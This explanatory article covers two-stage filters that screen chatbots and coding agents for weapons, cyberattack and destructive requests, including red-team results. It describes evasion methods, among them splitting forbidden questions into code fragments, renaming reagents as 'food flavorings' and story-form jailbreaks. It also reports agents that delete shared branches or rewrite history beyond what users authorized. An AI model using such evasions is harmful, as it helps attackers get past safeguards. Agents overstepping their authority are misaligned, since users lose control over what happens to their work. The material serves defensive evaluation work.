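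The test set held about 7,000 exchanges in which people hired to attack the system tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. Automated graders decided whether each answer was harmful, and an attack counted as successful if a harmful answer got past the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs. They then averaged the logits of two classifiers at a time and compared the pairs at the same refusal rate.

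The probe and the small classifier together let the fewest attacks through, substantially fewer than either did alone. Pairing the two text-reading classifiers helped much less, even though that pair takes more compute to run. The probe alone missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching the small classifier, so its low compute use did not obviously reduce recall.

To explain the difference, Cunningham and colleagues ranked the exchanges by each classifier's score and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two classifiers put all the exchanges in the same order. The correlation was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two text-reading classifiers. They take this to mean that the probe's errors are more independent.

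That reading is plausible, but the rankings cover all the exchanges, and only a small share are errors. If the 1.4% is a share of all 7,000, the probe missed only about 100. Two classifiers could rank thousands of obvious attacks differently and still miss the same 100. The drop in successful attacks is better evidence than the correlation because it measures the misses directly.

The team also chose each pair's weight on the test set, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. The effect is probably small, since each pair has only one weight and the probe and small classifier together did nearly as well with equal weights.

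The correlation covers only attack attempts. A low correlation on attacks would reduce recall in a cascade that needs two flags, but it helped here because the team averaged the scores. The team did not report how much the models' false alarms overlap. Setting each pair's threshold on WildChat accounts for that overlap in ordinary conversation, but perhaps not in scientists' requests, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text-reading classifiers did.

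Cunningham and colleagues also tried the probe and the small classifier as a cascade, an early version of the one Anthropic later deployed. On the same set of exchanges, the cascade let through fewer attacks than the small classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation.

### Attacks that never reach the second model

Two models can have very different weaknesses and still make a poor cascade. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested a jailbreak filter called GuardChain, which works in three stages:

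1. Regular expressions, which are fixed text patterns, look for known signs of attack.
2. LightGBM, a classifier made of many small decision trees, scores the prompt on an ordinary processor (CPU), mainly from how often words and letter sequences occur.
3. Mamba-130M, a neural network with about 130 million parameters, examines the remaining prompts on a graphics processor (GPU).

LightGBM, the first model, blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those that score below 0.35, and escalates the rest.

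The first test used 5,924 prompts from the same nine public collections as the training data. The regular expressions settled 18% of them and LightGBM settled 80%, which left 2% for Mamba. Majhi and colleagues mainly report F1, a single score that combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). GuardChain's F1 was 0.911, lower than the 0.968 of LightGBM alone. The regular expressions and LightGBM without Mamba scored 0.909, so the drop occurred before the GPU stage, and Mamba received too few prompts to reverse it.

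Majhi and colleagues chose a CPU classifier and Mamba partly because the two seemed to fail on different prompts. When they compared Mamba with another CPU classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), only 23% of the errors overlapped, but that is still much more than expected by chance. If the SVM's roughly 230 errors and Mamba's roughly 250 were independent, both models would be wrong on about ten prompts, or about 2% of the prompts that at least one model got wrong. If the 23% is also a share of those prompts, the correlation between the models' errors is about 0.35.

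To see how the CPU classifiers handled unfamiliar attacks, they were trained on four of the collections and tested on the other five. The test set had 3,196 attacks and 100 harmless prompts.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 | Average delay | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions and LightGBM | 889 | 3 | 0.435 | 37.4 ms | – |
| GuardChain, all three stages | 1,286 | 7 | 0.573 | 42.8 ms | $3.58 |
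| Mamba alone | about 3,116 | about 42 | 0.981 | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |

Without Mamba, the filter missed 2,307 attacks, or 72%. Majhi and colleagues attribute this to how LightGBM represents text. Words absent from the training data get almost no weight, so an attack in new vocabulary contains little that LightGBM can detect as suspicious. LightGBM therefore gives the prompt a confidently low score, whereas an uncertain score would have triggered a second check.

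The paper describes all 2,307 attacks as misjudged too confidently to be escalated, but its results show that Mamba recovered 397 of them. The remaining 1,910, or 60% of all attacks, were missed. Most of these probably never reached Mamba, which caught 97.5% of attacks when it was run on every prompt.

The gap between 0.573 and 0.981 exaggerates how much better Mamba is, though. Because 97% of the test prompts were attacks, a filter that blocked everything would score 0.985. Mamba alone flagged about 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate too high for any public chatbot, while GuardChain flagged seven. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the attacks were to Mamba, because every test, including the one that mixed all nine collections, used the same trained version of it.

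The cascade was cheaper than Mamba alone but slower. LightGBM alone took 49.4 milliseconds per prompt, twice as long as Mamba, and saved money only because CPUs cost less to rent. Majhi and colleagues estimated the costs from delays measured on their own servers and Amazon's list prices. The $3.58 estimate seems to include the cost of running Mamba on each escalated prompt but not the cost of the LightGBM check before it. Including that check raises the estimate to about $4.15, still well below $6.80.

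Widening the band of scores that triggers escalation helps. On the unfamiliar attacks, widening it from 0.05 to 0.15 on each side raised F1 from 0.478 to 0.573. A separate test used the SVM instead of LightGBM on prompts disguised with altered spellings and invisible characters. There, widening the band from 0.05 to 0.35 raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.82, but 55% of the prompts then went to Mamba, which removes much of the reason for having a cascade. Majhi and colleagues suggest widening the band only when a prompt contains many word sequences that were absent from the training data, which would make unfamiliarity a reason to escalate, whatever the score.

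### Ways to make the errors differ

Buying the second model from a different company is the easiest change, but models from different companies still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 97% for two related Llama models from Meta, and more than 99% for a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection. More accurate models had more similar errors, so buying two better models is unlikely to solve the problem.

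*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found some of the same pattern between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude models. On six of 46 difficult science questions, all four models in the comparison were wrong, and the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude tended to be confident. The sample is small, and not every comparison was statistically significant.

Neither result translates directly into a value of ρ for a filter. A filter answers only yes or no, so two models that are both wrong always agree, and the relevant measure is how often they are wrong together. The studies do show that having different brand names is weak evidence that two models make mistakes independently.

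*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* argues that two medical tests can be assumed to make independent errors only when they detect different biological signs, such as visible tissue damage and the germ's DNA. The equivalent in a security filter is a second model that examines something the first doesn't. For example, a probe reads activations while a classifier reads text, and a checker for an AI agent can look at the agent's actions without its explanations. A fixed rule can check whether an email's recipient is in the user's address book, which no wording in the email can change.

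Safeguards that look different may still depend on the same thing. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examines a stack of seven defenses, including a guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that queries the chatbot several times with slightly altered text and takes a vote. All seven protect the same chatbot, and only measurement can show whether this makes them fail together. The Anthropic experiment is encouraging because its probe depended entirely on the protected model's activations, yet adding it to the text classifier still helped.

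Training the two models on different data may help, because classifiers trained on the same examples may both treat security vocabulary as a sign of attack, whatever their design. New training data can also reduce a classifier's errors on unfamiliar attacks. In tests by Majhi and colleagues, an LLM classifier built on Google's Gemma had an F1 of 0.795 on unfamiliar attacks and 0.997 after training on a mix of all nine collections. That mix included the five collections used in the test, so it probably contained many of the test prompts, and the gain on truly new attacks would be smaller.

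If the second-stage model labels the training data for the first, the first will also learn some of its mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, the probe learned from a larger text classifier's scores, on examples from the same training set used for the larger and small classifiers. The probe still complemented the small classifier, so using different evidence mattered more than having separate data, at least in that case. Of the three approaches, using different evidence has the best support from tests on actual filters.

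Attackers look for inputs that both models miss, so models whose errors seem unrelated on a fixed test set may share more errors once deployed.

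## How do AI companies screen chat for dangerous requests with two models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described chat filters that run a model that uses little compute first, followed by a more careful one. All three filters target a narrow set of dangers, mainly help with biological and chemical weapons or with cyberattacks. The companies measured most of the results below themselves, on their own test questions and traffic.

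Anthropic's filter is the best documented because Cunningham and colleagues compare four successive versions of it. The first version had two models, but they did not form a cascade.

### One filter for the prompt and one for the answer

Anthropic introduced the first version, Constitutional Classifiers, in 2025. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what the chatbot may help with. The rules permit college chemistry homework, for example, but not the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group under the chemical weapons treaty. Anthropic generated artificial examples from these rules and trained the classifiers on them.

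One classifier read the user's prompt, and the other read the chatbot's answer as it appeared, without seeing the prompt. The system blocked the exchange if either classifier flagged it, so neither could clear the other's false alarms. Anthropic says the pair cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The pair also increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

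Attackers later found a gap between the two classifiers. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a forbidden question into pieces, for instance as functions in a program, and tells the chatbot to reassemble and answer it. The prompt looks like ordinary code to the input classifier. The attacker can also tell the chatbot to disguise its answer, such as by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that it resembles a recipe to the output classifier.

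These disguises make the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test. Its accuracy fell to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the difference between the two attacks because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### Reading the whole exchange

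Anthropic's second version replaced both filters with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, then scores the conversation again after each batch of tokens the chatbot writes. It saves its intermediate results so that it does not have to reprocess earlier text each time.

This required no special training. The existing input classifier, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, worked well when it received the answers too. But it was larger than the old output classifier, so running it on every answer increased the compute the filter used by 50%.

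The third version was a cascade of the two text-reading classifiers that Anthropic compared with the linear probe. The extra-small classifier ran first and the small one second. The team set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier internal testing. It set the second so that the larger classifier, running alone, would flag 0.1% of the WildChat conversations. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The cascade used less than a fifth of the computation of the single exchange classifier, though much of that saving came from newer, more efficient models.

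### How a probe scores an unfinished answer

The fourth version replaced the extra-small classifier in the first stage with a linear probe. Users see an answer while the chatbot is still writing it, so the probe has to judge text whose ending does not exist yet. It computes a new logit, z, for every token, and one odd token can produce a very high value. Training therefore uses the average over the last M tokens:

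z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

Anthropic averaged logits over a window of 16 tokens. Suppose fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8. Alone, that one token would mean a 99.97% probability of harm and would stop the answer, but the average is −3.25, which means a probability of about 4%. If all sixteen tokens had a logit of 3, the probability would be 95%. In Anthropic's tests, both much shorter and much longer windows let more attacks through.

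On live traffic the probe uses an exponential moving average instead:

eₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly older tokens lose influence. The filter then only has to store one number per conversation instead of the last 16 logits.

The training labels cause a second problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two conversations might open with the same harmless chemistry lesson, after which one moves on to nerve agents and is labeled "harmful", while the other stays harmless. Ordinary training would penalize the probe for rating the lesson harmless in the first conversation and for rating it harmful in the second. The probe would end up giving the lesson a 50% probability of being harmful, although nothing in it is dangerous.

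Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position in the text a weight:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The sum runs over all positions in the exchange, and τ controls how much of the weight goes to the highest scores (Anthropic used τ = 1). The training penalty at each position is wₜ times the usual penalty, which grows as the probe's probability moves away from the label.

For example, if a harmful exchange has three positions with averaged logits of −3, −3 and 3, the weights are about 0.25%, 0.25% and 99.5%. The "harmful" label therefore affects almost only the last position, and the probe can still treat the first two as harmless. If the same logits came from a harmless exchange, nearly the whole penalty would fall on the false alarm at the last position. This suits a live filter, where one flag is enough to cut off the rest of an answer.

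Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. Probes that read every layer of the chatbot did better than probes that read only some. The scoring in these tests favours all the classifiers, because the team counted an attack as stopped if a classifier flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared. They acknowledge that this may understate how many attacks succeed.

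Long texts are still difficult for this kind of scoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, the Google DeepMind paper, tested several ways of combining token scores on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| Way of combining token scores | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of an exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
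| Highest ten-token window, with learned token weights | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging the probe's scores over the whole prompt hides a short attack. Taking the highest score avoids that, but a longer text gives the probe more chances to raise a false alarm. The second row resembles what Anthropic does on live traffic, but Google DeepMind trained its probe without the averaging or the weighting, so the 13.6% may not apply to Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues cut their test conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so the question remains open for very long ones.

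### The system on live traffic

The fourth version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works as follows:

1. The probe reads Sonnet's activations throughout every answer.
2. If its score stays below a threshold, nothing else happens.
3. If the score passes the threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange.
4. The filter combines the two logits and refuses if the result is above a second threshold.

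The combination is

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

The probe therefore has slightly more say than the larger model that checks its work. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a probability of 80% and the classifier gives it 10%. The weighted logit is −0.23, or 44%, so a final threshold of 50% would let the exchange through. If the probe had said 99.9%, the result would be 94%, and the same filter would refuse despite the classifier's doubts. The classifier can clear a mild suspicion but not a very confident one. (The 50% threshold is invented, since the paper gives the weights but not the thresholds.)

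In a shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the filter on live traffic and recorded its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the whole filter would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. The 0.05% includes any real attacks that the filter caught, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%.

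### What the red-teamers found

Anthropic tested all four versions by paying outsiders to attack them, which is called red-teaming. Each participant received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and looked for one strategy that would make the chatbot answer all of them. The largest rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

An LLM graded the answers using a checklist for each question, which it wrote from the answers of a model without safeguards. An attack on a question succeeded if the reply scored at least half as much as that model did. Anthropic called a strategy a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. A strategy that works on most questions in a field is a universal jailbreak, and the strictest test in the paper requires success on all eight questions.

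| Version | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

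Compute use fell sharply, but the evidence on robustness is much weaker because the last three versions had only eight high-risk vulnerabilities in total. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the cascade, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The table therefore can't show that the final system is safer than the cascade. It does suggest that reading the whole exchange helped, since the three versions that did so had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, while the version that did not had 13 in 695,000.

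Even that comparison is not entirely fair. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with their checklists, and changed the rewards to favour universal jailbreaks. The versions in the table also guarded different chatbots. The first guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two Claude Opus 4, and the last Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the chatbot matters little because the whole system's robustness depends mostly on how robust the classifiers are.

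The number of vulnerabilities per query measures how much work people needed to find a strategy that beat the filter. It isn't a false-negative rate, because a strategy may succeed nearly every time once people have found it.

Paid participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to jailbreak the final system, and none found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. They had not found one for the cascade either, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. The participants' failure is therefore weak evidence that the final system has no universal jailbreak.

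Anthropic's announcement says that the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is an 87% drop from the original system, whose rate was 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But Anthropic's later version of the original design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system also refuses 140 more requests per million than the cascade did (0.050% compared with 0.036%). These rates come from different periods and different chatbots, so part of that gap may reflect who was using the chatbot.

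During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that some jailbreaks got through because of bugs in the surrounding software rather than classification errors. They recommend testing the complete system from end to end.

### Google DeepMind's probe and Gemini

Google DeepMind tested a cascade for detecting cyberattack requests that differs from Anthropic's in two ways. It checks only prompts, and its probe can allow or block clear cases by itself. An ordinary Gemini model with a written instruction judges the rest.

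The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall results but made different mistakes:

| Test set | Error measured | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Legitimate security questions | flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain attack requests | missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Known jailbreaks | missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that develop over several turns | missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
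| Attacks rewritten as stories | missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A cascade that sent about 8% of requests to Flash had a lower weighted error than either model alone. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The paper also reports that a cascade of the two can beat Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. The saving is clear, but the improvement in accuracy is uncertain because the error bars overlap. Sending more requests to Flash beyond the best point made the results worse.

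Anthropic's announcement claims that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a chatbot's internal activations than its final output. This is plausible, but the evidence so far is mixed. In the figures above, Google DeepMind's probe resisted known jailbreaks better than Flash did but missed twice as many attacks in story form. The paper also concludes that its methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt. The claim may still hold for Anthropic's probe, which monitors answers as well as prompts.

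Google DeepMind says these findings informed its deployment of probes in Gemini. The paper does not announce a deployment of the cascade, whose results come from test sets.

### OpenAI checks the subject first

OpenAI introduced its two-stage filter for biological and chemical risks in 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can browse the web and use other tools. The agent was the first product OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in that field, the level at which a model might help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI says in the agent's system card, a document describing its safeguards, that the filter covers all of the product's traffic. In the later card for GPT-5, OpenAI says it extended the same protection to all traffic for that model's reasoning versions.

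The first stage is a fast topic filter for biology and other restricted fields. If it flags a message, a slower reasoning model compares the content with a written list of categories, called a taxonomy, and the filter blocks content in the high-risk ones. The most important categories in the biological taxonomy are:

- **Biological weaponization:** help with almost no legitimate use, such as evading the checks that companies run on orders for DNA.
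- **High-risk dual use:** practical help with designing, modifying, growing or spreading a biological agent, even if the purpose could be a vaccine.
- **Low-risk dual use:** general explanations that would not directly enable anyone to do the laboratory work.

A topic classifier can't distinguish these three categories, because all of them are biology. They differ in how much practical help the answer gives, so the second stage needs a model that can reason about that difference.

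OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how that second model works. OpenAI calls its internal version Safety Reasoner, and gpt-oss-safeguard is a version that anyone can download. The model receives a policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts.

An ordinary classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, not from the policy itself, so changing the rules means labelling new examples and training it again. With Safety Reasoner, OpenAI can edit the policy text instead. The company often starts a launch with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

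That flexibility takes a lot of compute, with safety reasoning using as much as 16% of the total in some launches. This figure isn't directly comparable to the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for its filter, because it is a maximum and OpenAI's safety reasoning also covers images and video. OpenAI limits the compute needed by running small, high-recall classifiers first. In some cases it also runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user reads the answer, so the user may see part of a dangerous answer before the filter blocks it.

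OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform its reasoning model, gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests considering such a classifier for more complex risks.

### Pausing an answer for a second check

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes another kind of first stage. The two larger of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, have "activation classifiers" that read the model's internal activations while it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the filter pauses the text going to the user. A separate check then decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the answer ends there, and otherwise it continues.

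A false alarm from the activation classifier therefore causes a pause instead of a refusal. Unlike with a background check, the user sees no more of the answer until the second model has decided. OpenAI applies this system only to higher-risk uses, where it also sends worrying conversations to the safety reasoner.

The topic filter still scans every conversation. For Sol and Terra, it now uses both classifiers that read activations and classifiers like those in GPT-5.5, and it escalates a conversation if any of them flags it. This "either" rule in the first stage causes extra false alarms, which the reasoning model then has to clear.

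OpenAI published the following recall figures for this two-stage filter:

| Field | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

These results are for the two stages together, so they do not show whether the topic classifier failed to escalate the 19.4% of cybersecurity cases that the filter missed or the reasoning model cleared them. The difference matters for fixing the filter, because a better reasoning model can't help with conversations that never reach it. OpenAI's table also reports recall without a false-positive rate, so it gives only half of the operating point. The test set was deliberately difficult, with many borderline cases, so recall on more obvious attacks is probably higher.

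The overall figures indicate how much the prompt and answer checks share mistakes, assuming that "overall" means the filter flagged the prompt, the answer or both, and that all three columns refer to the same conversations. If the two checks made independent errors, overall recall would be 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity. Checking the prompt catches about half of the biology conversations in which the filter misses the answer, but only about 4% of the cybersecurity ones, presumably because the same models apply the same policy to both prompt and answer.

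OpenAI argues that a single missed answer matters less than these rates suggest. Making a biological weapon or carrying out a serious cyberattack takes many steps, and an attacker would need help with many of them. If the filter had a recall of 80.6% and each answer were an independent test, an attacker who needed five answers would get all five past it about once in 3,600 tries.

The weak point in that argument is that it assumes independence between answers. A universal jailbreak that works for one answer is likely to work for the next, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic both concentrate their testing on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for them automatically. With the best one it found, and no blocking, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak. So this attack barely reduced the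 model's performance, unlike the disguises used against Anthropic's first filter. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI added further protections.

Outside testers at the UK's AI Security Institute did better, finding universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing that the card describes, often within hours. They could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and see the classifiers' decisions, which real attackers can't. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

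OpenAI also says that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier models' safeguards, and that harmless users will notice. The company lets people in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. False alarms then do less harm because the user still gets an answer, so the operator can tolerate more of them.

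The system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, describes the same two stages and activation classifiers. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested the protected versions of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

False refusals rose from 1% to 4.7%. SecureBio included both refusals by the chatbot itself and blocks by the filter in these rates. OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more biology requests than its predecessor, so the two-stage filter may have caused little of the increase.

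### Should the first stage look for a topic or an attack?

Anthropic's first stage screens for attacks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has tested the two approaches side by side in these papers and system cards, so this comparison is based mostly on how the approaches work.

A topic filter can flag a request without detecting the attacker's trick, as long as the subject remains visible. A request about growing a virus is still about biology when someone puts it inside a new kind of role-play. An attack filter may need further training to detect that role-play. This favours topic filters when attackers keep inventing new methods.

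Disguises that hide the subject, like the riddle about "winter's breath", have the opposite effect, although a text classifier can still catch the subject when the answer appears. A topic classifier that reads activations might do better, since the chatbot has to work out what the riddle means before it can answer. The activation-based topic classifiers in GPT-5.6 could have this advantage, but the card doesn't report a test of it.

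The two approaches also send different users' conversations to the second stage. A topic filter regularly escalates a virologist's questions but almost never a novelist's. Its escalation rate therefore depends on the customers' work, and it might send nearly all of a drug company's traffic to the reasoning model. An attack filter can pass most of the virologist's questions, but it may escalate a harmless role-play on any subject. It does not necessarily escalate less overall, since Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic and biology could well make up a smaller share of a general chatbot's conversations.

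Cybersecurity is harder for a topic filter than biology because the subject has no clear boundary. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* points out that requests for help with an attack closely resemble legitimate security work and somewhat resemble ordinary programming. A broad filter would escalate much of what programmers ask, while a narrow one would miss attacks that look like routine code. OpenAI's lower recall for cybersecurity fits this explanation, though the reasoning model may also be less accurate in this field.

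Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI has used both approaches. The topic filter scans every conversation. In higher-risk uses, the activation classifiers also check directly for harm, so a request can still reach the safety reasoner if its subject is hidden well enough to get past the topic filter.

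## How does two-stage checking work for AI agents?

A command that deletes files may be what the user wanted in one session but cause serious damage in another. A filter for agents therefore has to compare each action with the user's instructions, which a chat filter rarely needs to do.

The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code originally asked for the user's approval before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic says people stop paying close attention to what they approve over time. In auto mode, a two-stage classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

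### One command from start to finish

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by their names and issued a command to delete them. The user may only have meant the copies on their own computer. In auto mode, that command would go through the following steps:

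1. Claude Code compares the command with its allow rules. These let through tools that can't change anything (such as file search), edits inside the project folder, and commands that the user has chosen to always allow. A shell command that deletes branches normally matches none of these rules, so it goes to the classifier.
2. The first check reads the session and answers with a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow. Its prompt tells it to err towards blocking. If it answers "no", the command runs straight away.
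3. If it answers "yes", the second check reads the same text with a different final instruction, which asks for careful reasoning. It compares the command with a list of forbidden actions, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for.
4. Deleting shared branches is destructive and hard to reverse, and "clean up" is too vague to authorize it. The second check therefore blocks the command, and the agent has to find another way.

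Both checks ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, when Anthropic described the system. The default list has more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off logs and bypassing review to push changes. The classifier has to judge an action by its effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier considers what the script does.

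Like any first stage, the allow rules limit recall. Many users had written broad rules to avoid the constant requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule for shell commands by June 2026. Some of these rules allowed any Python script, which in practice allows almost any action. Auto mode ignores the broad rules and keeps the narrow ones, though Anthropic admits that its list of rules to ignore will always be incomplete.

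### What the classifier does not see

Both checks receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other actions it issues. Claude Code strips out the agent's explanations and everything the tools return.

Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because the agent could use them to mislead it, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved a deletion. Withholding tool output protects against prompt injection. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website and the agent follows it, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still detect that the command sends secrets to an outside address and that the user never asked for this.

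The classifier sometimes lacks context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs for the classifier. Including the explanations and tool output made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

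Anthropic has since added some facts about the agent's environment to the classifier's input. When the agent is about to send code to a repository, the input now includes whether that repository is public or private. When the agent is about to run a command that could discard unsaved changes, the input includes those changes. The agent can't alter these facts by describing its action persuasively.

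Auto mode adds two checks when an agent delegates a task to a second agent, called a subagent. It checks the task before the handover, because afterward the subagent's classifier would treat the task as a request from the user rather than the agent's own choice. When the subagent finishes, auto mode reviews everything it did before returning the results, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If this review flags a problem, auto mode adds a warning to the results.

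### What the second check gains and loses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The last column of the table is calculated from the published error rates.

| Test set | First check alone | Both checks | Share of the first check's flags that the second confirms |
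|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 8.5% wrongly flagged | 0.4% wrongly blocked | 5% |
| Real overeager actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed | 89% |
| Synthetic data thefts | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed | 96% |

The first check flags 93.4% of the overeager actions, and the two checks together block 83%, so the second check confirms 89% (83 / 93.4) of the overeager actions it receives. On harmless traffic, the second check confirms only 40 of about 850 false alarms.

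The second check therefore lets through about 95% of the actions that the first check flagged by mistake, along with 11% of the overeager actions it correctly caught. This is a good trade for users who would otherwise be interrupted constantly, but it more than doubles the number of missed overeager actions. The 17% is a rough estimate because the sample has only 52 actions.

The filter is about 200 times as likely to block an overeager action as a harmless one (83% versus 0.4%). Most blocks could still be false alarms if overeager actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, about 17% of blocks would be correct, or roughly five false blocks for every correct one. Anthropic doesn't report how common overeager actions are.

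Auto mode runs both checks on the same model with separate prompts, the design that Noumi and colleagues warned against, yet the second check clears most of the first one's false alarms. This is probably because the first check must give an immediate answer and lean towards blocking, while the second allows time to analyze what the command does and whether the user wanted it.

Anthropic did not publish the second check's results on all traffic, so the table can't show how much accuracy the cascade loses compared with careful reasoning about every action. On its own, the second check must catch at least the 83% of overeager actions that the cascade catches. Anthropic also says it designed the first check to have higher recall than the second, so the second check's recall is between 83% and the first check's recall of about 93%.

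In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then overwrite the project's history. The request is related to the action, but it doesn't authorize that much damage. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one.

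The first check had flagged about six in ten of the missed overeager actions, but the second cleared them. This fits Anthropic's explanation, because a model that reasons about consent has more chances to find a reason to allow an action. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt, but the changes it tried did more harm than good.

### How a block becomes a retry

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process.

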